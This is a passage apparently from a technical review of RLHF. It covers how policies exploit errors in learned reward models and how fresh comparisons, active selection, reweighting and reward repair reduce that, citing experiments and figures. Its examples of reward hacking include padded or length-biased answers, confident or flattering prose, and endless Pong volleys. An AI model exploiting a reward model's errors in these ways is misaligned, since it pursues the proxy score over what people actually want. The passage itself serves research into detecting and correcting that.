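Researchers encountered this problem when they used ensembles to score trajectories. In 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported that ensembles help mitigate overoptimisation. Later that year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) aims to explain mathematically why ensembles help. It also shows that the loss from training on an imperfect proxy grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, so an error that the whole ensemble misses does more harm when the penalty is weaker.

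Some methods leave confident pairs unchecked and also train on the ensemble's labels for them. *AERO* asks an expensive labeller about prompts on which the ensemble is uncertain and lets the ensemble label the rest. For each remaining prompt, it picks the pair with the most confident average prediction and uses that prediction as the label. This saves money when the ensemble is right, but if all the members overrate long answers, it adds their shared error to the training data as if someone had confirmed it.

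### A Bayesian measure of uncertainty

Cercola and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a single reward model and a measure of how firmly the data determine its parameters. Their method, the Laplace approximation, estimates this from how steeply the training loss rises as the parameters move away from their best-fitting values. The more slowly the loss rises, the wider the range of values that fit the data almost equally well, and the less certain the scores that depend on them. Calculating this for a whole language model would be impractical, so they did it only for the final layer of about 512 parameters.

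To select a pair, the method draws one plausible set of scores for the candidate answers and takes the highest-scoring answer. It then chooses a rival using a weighted mix of two criteria: how likely the rival is to win, and how uncertain the predicted result is.

A larger reward model, not people, labelled pairs of answers from a language model with 70 million parameters. The baseline drew both answers at random. With 1,400 labels, the new reward model predicted unseen preferences with 59.7% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for the baseline, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 labels, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but from one run each. The baseline did slightly worse with more labels, which suggests that chance had a large influence. The best setting at 3,500 labels ignored uncertainty when choosing the rival answer and picked strong candidates. Cercola and colleagues didn't test whether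 the better reward models produced better policies.

### Looking for behaviour that past comparisons don't cover

A reward model can be confident about trajectories unlike any that people have compared. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore measure uncertainty by coverage. They represent each response as a list of numbers taken from inside a language model, and let ψ be the difference between the lists for the two responses in a pair. The uncertainty of the pair is

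b = γ √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ), with V = λI + the sum of ψψᵀ over all past comparisons.

V records which kinds of difference people have already judged. λ and γ are constants, and I is the identity matrix. The value of b is small for a familiar kind of difference and large for a new one.

Suppose there are only two features, length and informativeness, and λ and γ are both 1. In each of 99 past comparisons, one answer was longer and more informative than the other by equal amounts, so ψ was (0.71, 0.71). Another pair with the same ψ has an uncertainty of 0.1, while a pair that differs only in length, with ψ = (1, 0), has an uncertainty of 0.71. The second uncertainty is higher because the past comparisons could not separate the effect of length from that of informativeness. The formula gives this result however confident the reward model is. In practice, the formula works only if the numbers taken from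 the language model represent the two features separately.

The method adds a bonus based on b to the policy's training objective, rather than choosing from a pool of finished responses. The bonus makes the policy more likely to generate responses in poorly covered areas, and a labeller then compares those responses. In the main experiments, the labeller was again a reward model. After three rounds, the policy scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions with a different judge, compared with 36.1 for ordinary online training without a bonus and 40.1 for the best of the earlier exploration methods. When the labelling model was also the judge, the gain over ordinary training was only 1.6 percentage points on each of two sets of prompts.

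Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on programming problems, where the preferred program was the one that passed more tests. It solved 62.5% of easy problems, compared with 57.6% without the bonus, and 18.8% of medium ones, compared with 14.5%. These labels aren't affected by a reward model's mistakes, so they are better evidence that coverage helps, although running tests is very different from asking people for their opinions.

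### Letting a language model label first

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start from the observation that a language model can label easy pairs cheaply. GPT-4o labels all the data, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. For each pair they then calculate

margin = score of the answer GPT-4o preferred − score of the answer it rejected.

A large positive margin means the label fits the pattern the reward model learned from the rest of the data, so the method accepts the label. A margin near zero, or somewhat below it, suggests a hard or mislabelled pair, which the method sends to people. If the margin is strongly negative, the method reverses GPT-4o's label without asking anyone. Sharp bends in the curve of sorted margins mark the boundaries between these groups.

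The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the GPT-4o labels with the largest margins. The researchers ran several rounds of this on a quarter of the data, then had the final reward model label all the data. People labeled about 9,700 (6%) of the 161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers and about 6,500 (7%) of the 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The table shows how often another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the resulting policies to the starting policy.

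| Source of labels | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus the same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Surprisingly, 6% of the human labels worked better than all of them, but the experiment's design weakens this result. The "human" labels came from existing datasets. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on those datasets and reversed every label that disagreed with it, which was 25% of the labels for chatbot answers and 20% for summaries. They did this because both datasets contain many mistakes, and policies trained on the altered labels did win more often. But the reversals also removed genuine human judgements that are hard for a reward model to predict, so real labellers would contradict the scores more often than these labels did.

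The choice of pairs also accounts for less of the gain than the table suggests. In a separate test on chatbot answers with a weaker initial labeller, five rounds of the full method raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the method didn't repeat human labels or filter out doubtful ones, accuracy reached only 75.8%, although people still labelled pairs chosen by the same rule. Xu and colleagues call their random baseline a strawman, and they don't describe giving it the same repetition and filtering.

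RLTHF is good at finding labels that don't fit the rest of the data, but it is poorly suited to finding a bias that GPT-4o and the reward model share. Pairs affected by a shared bias have large positive margins, and people check fewer than one in a thousand of them. Where the reward model's scores strongly conflict with GPT-4o's label, the method treats the reward model as correct.

### Pairs on which the policy and the reward model conflict

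When the policy is a language model, the probabilities it assigns to answers also rank them. *Targeting Misalignment* (2025) compares this ranking with the reward model's and sends people the answers on which the two conflict most. One measure scores the conflict for individual answers. Another, the Kendall tau distance, compares whole rankings by counting the pairs of answers that they put in opposite orders. For example, if the policy's ranking is A, B, C, D and the reward model's is B, A, D, C, the rankings differ on two of the six pairs.

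*Targeting Misalignment* argues that strong conflicts between the reward model and the policy often mark "shared ignorance", where neither has enough information to be reliable. People's labels on the answers where these conflicts occur then help to correct both models. In experiments on two tasks, this improved the policy even when the proxy reward was biased.

When the reward model and the language model disagree, sometimes one of them is right. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) gives an example in which a reward model labelled a wrong answer as the better one. The language model's implicit reward, a score derived from its own probabilities, favoured the correct answer, with −3.4 against −8.9 for the wrong one. Such a disagreement can reveal an error even if the reward model is confident and every member of an ensemble agrees with it.

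The comparison has to use a policy that hasn't yet trained on the scores. The policy that maximises the average score minus the KL penalty satisfies

β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = r(x, y) − c(x),

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. Once training has fully succeeded, the implicit reward on the left therefore ranks the answers to any prompt exactly as the reward model does, whether the reward model is right or wrong. *Targeting Misalignment* avoids this by using the base model. That still leaves errors that the base model and the reward model have in common, such as a liking for confident prose that both picked up from similar text.

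### Where random selection does as well

Active selection often brings little benefit. Cercola and colleagues note that the 2017 ensemble rule made results worse on some of its original tasks. In *LEMUR* (2026), picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed gave a modest gain over random choice. The amount of behaviour each question covered mattered more than which clips people saw.

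Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on language models in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online direct preference optimisation, with labels on each policy's current answers. The active method first picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then chose the pairs of answers to those prompts with the largest gap in implicit reward. Several reward models and versions of GPT-5 provided the labels.

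The active method did not consistently improve how often the trained policy beat its starting point, and with GPT-5-mini as the labeller it did worse than random choice for one policy. Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that answers from the current policy are already informative, so a random sample contains most of the useful information.

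Active selection did help with one fragile model, Gemma-2B, when the goal was harmlessness. Under random selection, some runs collapsed, and average accuracy on general tests fell by 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the labeller. Under active selection, average accuracy hardly changed. The experiments covered only one active rule, and none of the labels came from people. If each label took an expert several minutes, a slower selection method could still be worthwhile, but only if it reduced the number of labels needed.

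How well a selection rule works also depends on the data, the model and the label budget. *ActiveDPO* (2025) predicts that different active methods will perform alike on very noisy data. It also found that two versions of one language model did best on different sets of comparisons, so a selection that helps one model may not suit another. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that one scheme gave better rankings than random pairs when labels were almost unlimited, but it recommends a different scheme, based on information gain, for small budgets.

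### Finding errors that the reward model makes confidently

Random selection also has the advantage of not depending on the reward model's own uncertainty estimates. Suppose a developer draws 100 random pairs for which the reward model predicts a 95% chance that people will choose the first answer. If these probabilities are accurate, people should contradict about five of the predictions, with only about a 1% chance of contradicting more than ten. Twenty contradictions would therefore expose a serious error that selection by ensemble spread isn't designed to find.

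A random sample finds common errors but can miss rare ones. If only one response in 10,000 uses an overrated trick, as in the earlier example, 1,000 random pairs have only an 18% chance of including it. Training the policy makes the trick more common and therefore easier to find. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) develops this idea into a theory of reward learning in which the policy acts as an adversary. Training the policy against the current reward model reveals the largest exploit, people judge the resulting trajectories, and their judgements are used to train the next reward model.

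Two trajectories from the same policy may share a fault, such as padding. If a fraction q of responses are padded, the chance that exactly one response in a random pair is padded is 2q(1 − q). This is 50% when half the responses are padded and about 2% when 99% are. People asked to choose between two padded answers can't show that they dislike padding, however many such pairs they see.

A trajectory with the fault therefore needs to be compared with one that lacks it. *DAPPER* (2025), a method for teaching skills to robots, compares the current policy with earlier versions, favouring those whose behaviour is easiest to tell apart from the current one. A developer can also take the second trajectory from a fixed reference policy. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, pairs from the current policy led to better results than pairs that matched a recent policy with the initial one, probably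 because the latter were too easy to judge. An easy comparison teaches the reward model little if it already predicts the winner, but a lot if people choose the trajectory it ranked lower.

Some selection rules favour such pairs, although they are meant to explore promising behaviour. *UBP2* (2026) ranks pairs by the ensemble's average prediction plus its standard deviation. Predictions of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 score 0.96, while 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 score 0.83, so the pair with the confident predictions goes to a person first. *PILAF* (2025) draws responses from two altered versions of the policy, one that favours responses with a high implicit reward and one that favours those with a low one. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) combines exploration with updates as often as after every batch of 64 choices, so that new labels soon affect what the policy generates.

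## Does retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons close the gap?

Fresh comparisons of the policy's latest trajectories close much of the gap between a reward model's scores and the labeller's judgement, but controlled experiments have not closed it completely. In iterated RLHF, developers repeat the training loop, collecting new comparisons each round. Each round corrects errors on the trajectories the policy is currently generating. The policy then generates different trajectories, on which the reward model may make new errors, so developers have to decide how often to repeat the process and what to keep from earlier rounds.

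### Comparisons throughout training or only at the start

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes continuously and in parallel. The policy trained on the reward model's current scores, people compared one- to two-second clips of the policy's recent behaviour, and the reward model trained on their choices. The scores therefore changed while the policy was learning from them. People judged less than 1% of what the policy did.

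Training used about 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari video game. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed behaviour from an untrained policy that moved at random. After that, the rate of new comparisons was proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of time steps so far, so it halved after 2 million steps and fell to a fifth after 8 million. This schedule gave the reward model a usable start and left some labels for behaviour that appeared only later. About 5,000 labels took five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

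The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the results were poor. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, perhaps because the early clips came from an untrained player that rarely won a point. A program that knew the game's real score supplied the labels in this test, so human error can't explain the failure.

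Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, extended the method to games that need more exploration. Their policy first imitated a human player, then trained on a reward model that received up to 6,800 labels, 500 at the start and the rest spread over training. They also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new policies on them from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to collect keys, the new policy repeatedly moved towards a key without picking it up. The frozen reward model had received fresh comparisons throughout the first policy's training, but those comparisons corrected the errors that the first policy ran into, and the new policy developed differently and ran into others.

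### Regular updates for chatbots

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same idea for a chatbot at the AI company Anthropic, updating the reward model and the policy about once a week with new human comparisons. They were trying to fix the reward model's weakness at high scores. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, explains that the first comparisons come from an initial model whose answers mostly deserve low rewards. A reward model trained on them has little evidence about what separates a good answer from an excellent one.

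To measure this weakness, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy on one model's scores and used the other model only to check the result. The two models gave similar scores early in training. Later, the first model's scores rose above the second's, which suggests that the policy had begun to benefit from errors that only the first model made. The test needs no new labels, so developers can run it throughout training. But, like an ensemble, it can't detect errors that both models share.

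One experiment tested whether fresh comparisons help when the total number of comparisons stays the same. One reward model was trained only on comparisons from early models, and a second on an equally large mixture that included comparisons from later, better models. People preferred the answers of the policy trained with the second reward model. This is some of the most direct evidence for iterated RLHF, because people both labeled the comparisons and judged the resulting policies.

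Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem in *Llama 2*, their paper on Meta's openly released chat models. A reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy's answers change, so they collected fresh comparisons on the latest version before each new round of training. According to Lambert, they collected the data in 14 stages.

Lambert adds that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. The published evidence is mainly reports that several rounds of training improved the final model, and these rarely separate the effect of fresh comparisons from that of more data or better instructions for labellers. He also notes that developers use "on-policy" loosely for preference data, to mean that the answers came from the current family of models, so a comparison can count as on-policy even if the policy has trained further since it generated the answers.

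### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025) studied the loop under controlled conditions. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as both the simulated labeller and the gold reward. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the labeller picked the better response in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the labels. They then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated almost every set-up eight times with different random seeds.

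The gap between the proxy and gold rewards narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, and ended below zero. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances, regardless of which comparisons the reward model had trained on. Improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

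Wolf and colleagues also rescaled the two rewards to the same mean and variance and compared their whole distributions, because an average score can hide errors. In every round, the distributions diverged again as training moved the policy far from the responses in the comparisons, and they diverged fastest in the first round. Retraining had corrected the scores for responses like those the labeller judged, but errors reappeared on responses less like them.

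The researchers compared several options for each of three decisions.

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The latest round; a sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling was best |
| Which reward to optimise | The latest reward model; the mean or minimum of all the models' scores; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
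| Where the policy restarts | The original starting policy; the previous round's policy; a point between policies | The original starting policy was most robust |

Pooling comparisons from all rounds helped most when the policy was between 50 and 200 nats from its starting point. Pooled comparisons are more varied than the latest ones and more numerous, with 4,000 by the fourth round instead of 1,000. Most of the advantage probably came from the larger number, because a sample of constant size drawn from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Freshness also mattered, since the latest 1,000 comparisons led to much better results than the first 1,000 had with the same starting policy.

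By contrast, Christiano and colleagues had trained their reward model for Atari games on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old labels wouldn't outweigh new ones. The four-round results suggest that discarding older labels wastes information, at least when there are few rounds and the labeller's preferences don't change. If people's standards shift over time, old labels may contradict new ones, a problem that can't appear with a simulated labeller whose preferences are fixed.

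Combining reward models was meant to give similar benefits to pooling without training on an ever larger dataset. With 70 million parameters, neither averaging the models' scores nor averaging their parameters into a single model did better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million, optimising the average or lowest score came close to pooling by the fourth round. Both methods require running every reward model on every response, so they save some training but need more computing each time the policy trains.

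The choice of starting policy had lasting effects. Restarting from the original policy each round, as Bai and colleagues did, discards what the policy learned along with any bad habits. Continuing from the previous round's policy keeps both. A policy that continued overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, although the reward model kept receiving fresh comparisons. Its outputs had become much more predictable, which leaves reinforcement learning with few different outputs to reward and probably gives the labeller less to compare.

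A compromise is to mix the parameters of two policies:

new starting point = (1 − η) × previous starting point + η × previous trained policy.

Setting η to 1 continues from the trained policy, and a smaller η moves only part of the way to it. Policies restarted this way improved steadily on average, especially with the larger reward models, but never overtook those restarted from the original policy. Runs that had gone badly wrong early did not recover under this method either.

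These failures depend partly on the experiment's design. Each round trained the policy for a fixed 6,000 steps, long enough for the reward to collapse in the first round. Stopping earlier would give the next round a less degraded policy, and Wolf and colleagues recommend it for anyone who doesn't restart from the original policy. The models were also very small by current standards. Even so, the result shows that a better reward model does not automatically repair a policy trained on a worse one.

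### Updating after every 64 choices

With four rounds of training, the policy changes a lot between corrections. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* tested much more frequent updates. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma language model. The simulated labeller was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The researchers compared four ways of using the labels.

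| Method | Source of the compared responses | When the reward model and policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | The latest policy | Every 25,600 labels, retraining both from their starting points |
| Online | The latest policy, with pairs picked at random | After every 64 labels, in small steps |
| Information-directed | The latest policy, with pairs picked by uncertainty | After every 64 labels, in small steps |

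The periodic method is ordinary iterated RLHF. Shorter periods improve the results, but each period requires retraining both models on all the data so far. The online method avoids this by adjusting the existing models slightly after each batch.

The information-directed method uses an ensemble of a hundred small networks on top of a single reward model. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the labeller compares the pair for which the networks' predictions vary most. In one example, the task was to decide whether a comment was positive or negative. Predictions varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They varied most for "positive" and "Neutral", where the labeller's choice gives the reward model information about the right answer.

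Earlier online methods tended to collapse after a certain number of batches. The researchers prevented this with what they call an affirmative nudge. For a pair of responses A and B, the policy receives the signal

P(A preferred to B) − 1/2 + ε

for response A, where P is the reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive number. A positive signal makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the reward model gives A an 80% chance of winning. Without the nudge, A receives 0.30 and B receives −0.30. With an invented ε of 0.02, A receives 0.32 and B receives −0.28.

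This small asymmetry removed the collapse, probably because making a response less probable frees probability for other responses, including nonsense, whereas the nudge slightly favours whatever the policy already writes. Returning to a version of the policy from before the collapse and making each update smaller both gave worse final policies. Updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model, did not match the online method.

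All three methods that used the latest policy's responses did much better than the offline method, measured by how often each trained policy's answers beat the starting policy's on 1,000 new prompts. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline method with 200,000.

The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation from fitted curves, and nobody has run the experiment. The curves have the form

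win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted separately for each method. The projection extends the offline curve from about 200,000 labels to a billion, 5,000 times further. When b is small, a modest difference in win rate also corresponds to an enormous difference in labels. For example, if b were 0.1 for the offline method, halving the share of comparisons it loses, from 20% to 10%, would take 1,024 times as many labels. A 1,000-fold gain in labels could therefore mean a win rate of 90% instead of 80%, and a small error in b would change the projected gain a great deal.

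The online methods succeeded without restarting the policy, although continuing from the previous policy was the worst option in the four-round experiments. The difference may come from how far the policy moved between corrections. Wolf and colleagues trained the policy for 6,000 steps against an unchanging reward model, while the online methods updated the policy only twice between batches of labels, so errors in the scores had little time to affect it. The much larger reward model, the nudge and a penalty for moving away from a running average of recent policies may also have helped, but we can't tell from these two studies how much each contributed.

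Such frequent updates would be hard to arrange with paid labellers. Twenty thousand labels in batches of 64 require about 312 updates. Lambert describes data companies as typically delivering weekly, and at that rate the updates would take six years. A developer would need labellers who work continuously on live outputs from the policy, or an application that collects its users' choices.

### Reweighting old comparisons

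If fresh labels are slow or expensive to collect, developers can try to make better use of the labels they have. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrain the reward model on the original comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's output. This requires no new labels and no new responses from the policy for comparison.

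The method addresses a problem that more comparisons like the original ones would not solve. Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and get worse after that, but the reward model can represent only a straight line. If most of the compared answers have between 100 and 300 words, the best-fitting line slopes upwards, even with unlimited data. Once the policy writes answers of 300 to 500 words, the best-fitting line for those answers slopes downwards. A few long answers in the original comparisons may be enough to reveal this, but they have little influence on the fit unless they are given more weight. A reward model that could represent people's preferences exactly could fit both ranges at once.

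Each old comparison between responses A and B to a prompt x gets the weight

w = [π_new(A | x) × π_new(B | x)] / [π_old(A | x) × π_old(B | x)],

where π_old is the policy that wrote the responses and π_new is the current one. The reward model then trains on the usual loss multiplied by w. The probability that a person prefers A to B doesn't appear in the weight, because it is the same whichever policy wrote them. If the current policy is four times as likely as the old one to write each of two long answers, that comparison gets a weight of 16. If it is a quarter as likely to write each of two short answers, theirs gets a weight of 1/16.

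Large weights make the result depend on very few labels. Suppose 10 of 1,000 comparisons have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.5. By a standard formula, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), the weighted data are about as informative as 39 equally weighted comparisons. Raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1 reduces the imbalance but removes part of the correction. With a power of 0.5, weights of 16 and 1/16 become 4 and 1/4.

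Ackermann and colleagues prove a limit on the remaining error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the retrained reward model's loss on the current policy's responses exceeds the best achievable loss by no more than

4W × R_N + W × C × √(2 ln(2/δ) / N).

W is the largest possible weight, N is the number of comparisons, and C is the largest possible loss on one comparison. R_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily the reward model can fit random noise, and it shrinks as N grows. The error therefore disappears with enough comparisons, which ordinary training on the old data does not guarantee. But if the largest weight doubles, keeping the second term the same requires four times as many comparisons.

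This makes reweighting less useful as the policy moves further. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, a typical response from the current policy is about e^10, or 22,000, times as likely as it was under the old policy. A pair of such responses would have a weight of almost 500 million, but a dataset of ordinary size would almost certainly contain no such pair. The theory requires only that the old policy give each response some probability, as any language model does, but reweighting can't supply labels for responses that nobody compared. The robot arm that moved its spoon behind a person's head would pose the same problem.

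Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so the researchers retrain it only after a set number of updates. They report that the final policies are better than those from ordinary RLHF and direct preference optimisation on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. They caution that correcting this one source of error does not guarantee that training will reach the best policy.

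### The loop as a game

Four rounds or 300 updates may shrink the gap, but neither experiment shows where the process would end if it continued. One way to study this is to treat the loop as the game mentioned earlier, with the policy as the reward model's adversary. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* writes the goal as

minimise over reward models R̂ the maximum over policies π of | V_π(R) − V_π(R̂) |,

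where V_π(R) is the average total reward of policy π under people's true reward R, and V_π(R̂) is its average total under the reward model. A good reward model in this sense is one that no policy can make badly wrong.

The paper treats training a policy for the highest score as a search for the reward model's largest error. An invented example with three kinds of behaviour shows that the highest-scoring behaviour can differ from the one with the largest error.

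| Behaviour | True reward | Reward model's score | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 5 |

A policy trained on the scores settles on A, where people find nothing to correct. The adversary in the formula would choose C, where the error is largest. C is also the best behaviour, but the policy never produces it, so people can't correct the reward model for scoring it too low. Ordinary retraining is good at finding behaviour that the reward model overrates enough to rank first. To find good behaviour that the reward model underrates, the policy has to explore, for instance with the bonuses for unfamiliar responses described earlier.

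Wolf and colleagues draw a related distinction from the study of predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is stable if training a policy on it, comparing that policy's responses and retraining would give the same reward model again. A policy that has settled on A can leave the reward model stable even though C would be better. Retraining is sure to converge quickly to a single stable reward model only under certain conditions, one of which is that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition, since a slight change in scores can make a very different response the highest-scoring one. Repeated retraining could therefore keep replacing old errors with new ones.

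The game analysis includes a proof of convergence for learned simulators of the physical world, which applies to RLHF only by analogy. The proof also covers the average of the models from all rounds, while developers normally use the latest model. In experiments on four control tasks, the researchers collected data where the simulator's predictions were worst. Policies trained entirely in the resulting simulators came close to the best possible performance in the real environment, whereas the standard method failed on three of the four tasks. The researchers could measure each error by comparing the simulator's prediction with what happened. Errors in a model of human preferences can be found only through a person's judgement of a trajectory, and that judgement is noisy.

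### What simulated labellers can show about people

The Pong test and the four-round experiments used simulated labellers, so no human mistakes affected the labels, but the scores still drifted away from the true or gold reward. More careful labellers would therefore not remove the need for fresh comparisons. Simulation also makes it affordable to repeat experiments. One run of the four rounds took about 35 hours on a single processor, and collecting new human labels for every random seed would have been far more expensive.

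The number of labels needed in a simulation may not hold for human labels. Christiano and colleagues tested human and simulated labels on the same tasks. For the simulated robots, a human label ranged from half as useful as a simulated one to equally useful, depending on the task. In most Atari games, human labels gave results similar to or slightly worse than the same number of simulated labels, and often comparable to those from 40% fewer simulated labels. The human results came from a single run per task, while the simulated-label results were averages of three or five runs, so some of the difference may be chance.

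People did better than a simulated labeller that applies the true reward in two cases. The instructions for a four-legged robot told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this helped it learn to move. In the racing game Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking a car, while the simulated labeller gave credit only for what raised the game's score. But in the puzzle game Q\*bert, the policy trained on human labels failed to complete the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. A simulated labeller avoids such confusion but can't give the kind of guidance people gave for the robot and Enduro.

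The timing of labels also matters. Contractors worked at an uneven pace, so some stretches of training received many labels and others few. The researchers suggest this is one reason human labels were less effective, and they attribute one robot's irregular progress to a contractor who departed from the schedule. A simulated labeller answers immediately, so experiments with one omit the training a policy might do while it waits for people to respond.

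The labellers in these tasks also had a fairly clear standard, such as moving right as fast as possible. People comparing a chatbot's answers disagree with one another about a quarter of the time. The simulated labeller in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* reproduces some of this disagreement by choosing at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it sometimes picks the response it scores lower. But its underlying preferences never change, and it doesn't get tired or misread a question.

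The same simulated labeller also judged the final policies. A high win rate therefore shows that the policy learned this labeller's preferences, which may include mistakes learned from human data. Bai and colleagues' test with equal numbers of comparisons is better evidence of what people prefer, because human judges chose between the resulting policies. But those judges were crowdworkers, like the people who had supplied the labels. If both groups favoured confident or flattering answers, the loop would have trained the policy to give more of them, and the judges would have rated that as an improvement.

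## Can a reward be repaired only where people contradict it?

Retraining changes the whole reward model, including scores that were already right. An alternative is to keep a mostly sound hand-written reward and learn only a correction to it. In most simulated tests, this took fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. It works best when the original reward scores bad behaviour too highly. There is little evidence yet on whether a learned reward model can be repaired in the same way.

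Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill developed the main method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. It automates the trial and error in which designers usually write a reward, train a policy, notice unwanted behaviour and edit the formula. The starting reward is also a hand-written formula, not a model trained on preferences.

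### From a hand-written reward to a repaired one

A person supplies the proxy reward and a reference policy, which might imitate past human decisions or follow simple rules. The method then repeats five steps:

1. Train a policy on the proxy reward plus the correction, which is zero in the first round.
2. Draw k trajectories from the trained policy and k from the reference policy.
3. Ask a person to compare each of the first k trajectories with each of the second k, which makes k² pairs.
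4. Add these comparisons to those from earlier rounds and fit a new correction to all of them.
5. Add the new correction to the original proxy reward and start the next round.

The correction g is a neural network that adjusts the reward for a single transition (a state, the action taken there and the next state). For a trajectory A, g(A) is the sum of these adjustments, with later ones weighted less.

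Two trajectories from the trained policy will often exploit the same flaw in the reward, so choosing between them can't reveal the flaw. A trajectory from the reference policy probably doesn't exploit it, so comparing that trajectory with one from the trained policy can reveal the flaw.

### A loss with three parts

Many different corrections would fit the same preferences. The method chooses between them by adding two penalties to the usual preference loss:

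loss = preference loss + λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over agreed pairs + λ₂ × average of g(preferred)² over contradicted pairs.

A pair is agreed if the original proxy reward ranks it as the person did, and contradicted if it doesn't. Pairs stay in the same group even after the correction changes their scores.

The preference loss is the cross-entropy loss, applied to the corrected scores. The first penalty discourages changes to the reward for either trajectory in an agreed pair, assuming that a reward that ranks a pair correctly is probably also right about the transitions in it. The second penalty applies only to the preferred trajectory in a contradicted pair, so it discourages raising that trajectory's score but not lowering the rejected one's.

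In the experiments, λ₁ and λ₂ both equaled 10 divided by the number of agreed pairs. The penalties therefore weakened as the number of agreed pairs grew, so the preferences could outweigh them if the assumptions behind the penalties were wrong.

Suppose the proxy reward scores trajectory A at 10 and trajectory B at 6, but the person prefers B. With 100 agreed pairs, λ₂ is 0.1. The table shows the loss from this contradicted pair alone.

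| Correction | Scores of A and B | Preference loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 6 | 4.02 | 0 | 4.02 |
| Lower A by 5 | 5 and 6 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Raise B by 5 | 10 and 11 | 0.31 | 2.50 | 2.81 |
| Lower A and raise B by 2.5 each | 7.5 and 8.5 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

The last three corrections fit the label equally well, because each leaves B one point ahead. They differ in how A and B now compare with behaviour that nobody has judged. Suppose B is the reference policy's mediocre behaviour, and C and D are two other possible behaviours.

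| Behaviour | True reward | Proxy reward | After lowering A | After raising B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| B (reference policy) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the correction lowers A's reward, the next policy tries C, which is better than B. If it raises B's reward instead, the next policy copies the reference policy, so the next comparison is between B and itself and gives no new information.

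Even with the better correction, the policy never finds D. People prefer C to B, but the proxy reward already ranks them that way, so this preference doesn't change the correction. The paper gives a small example of the same failure. Like ordinary retraining, the method can miss good behaviour that the reward underrates.

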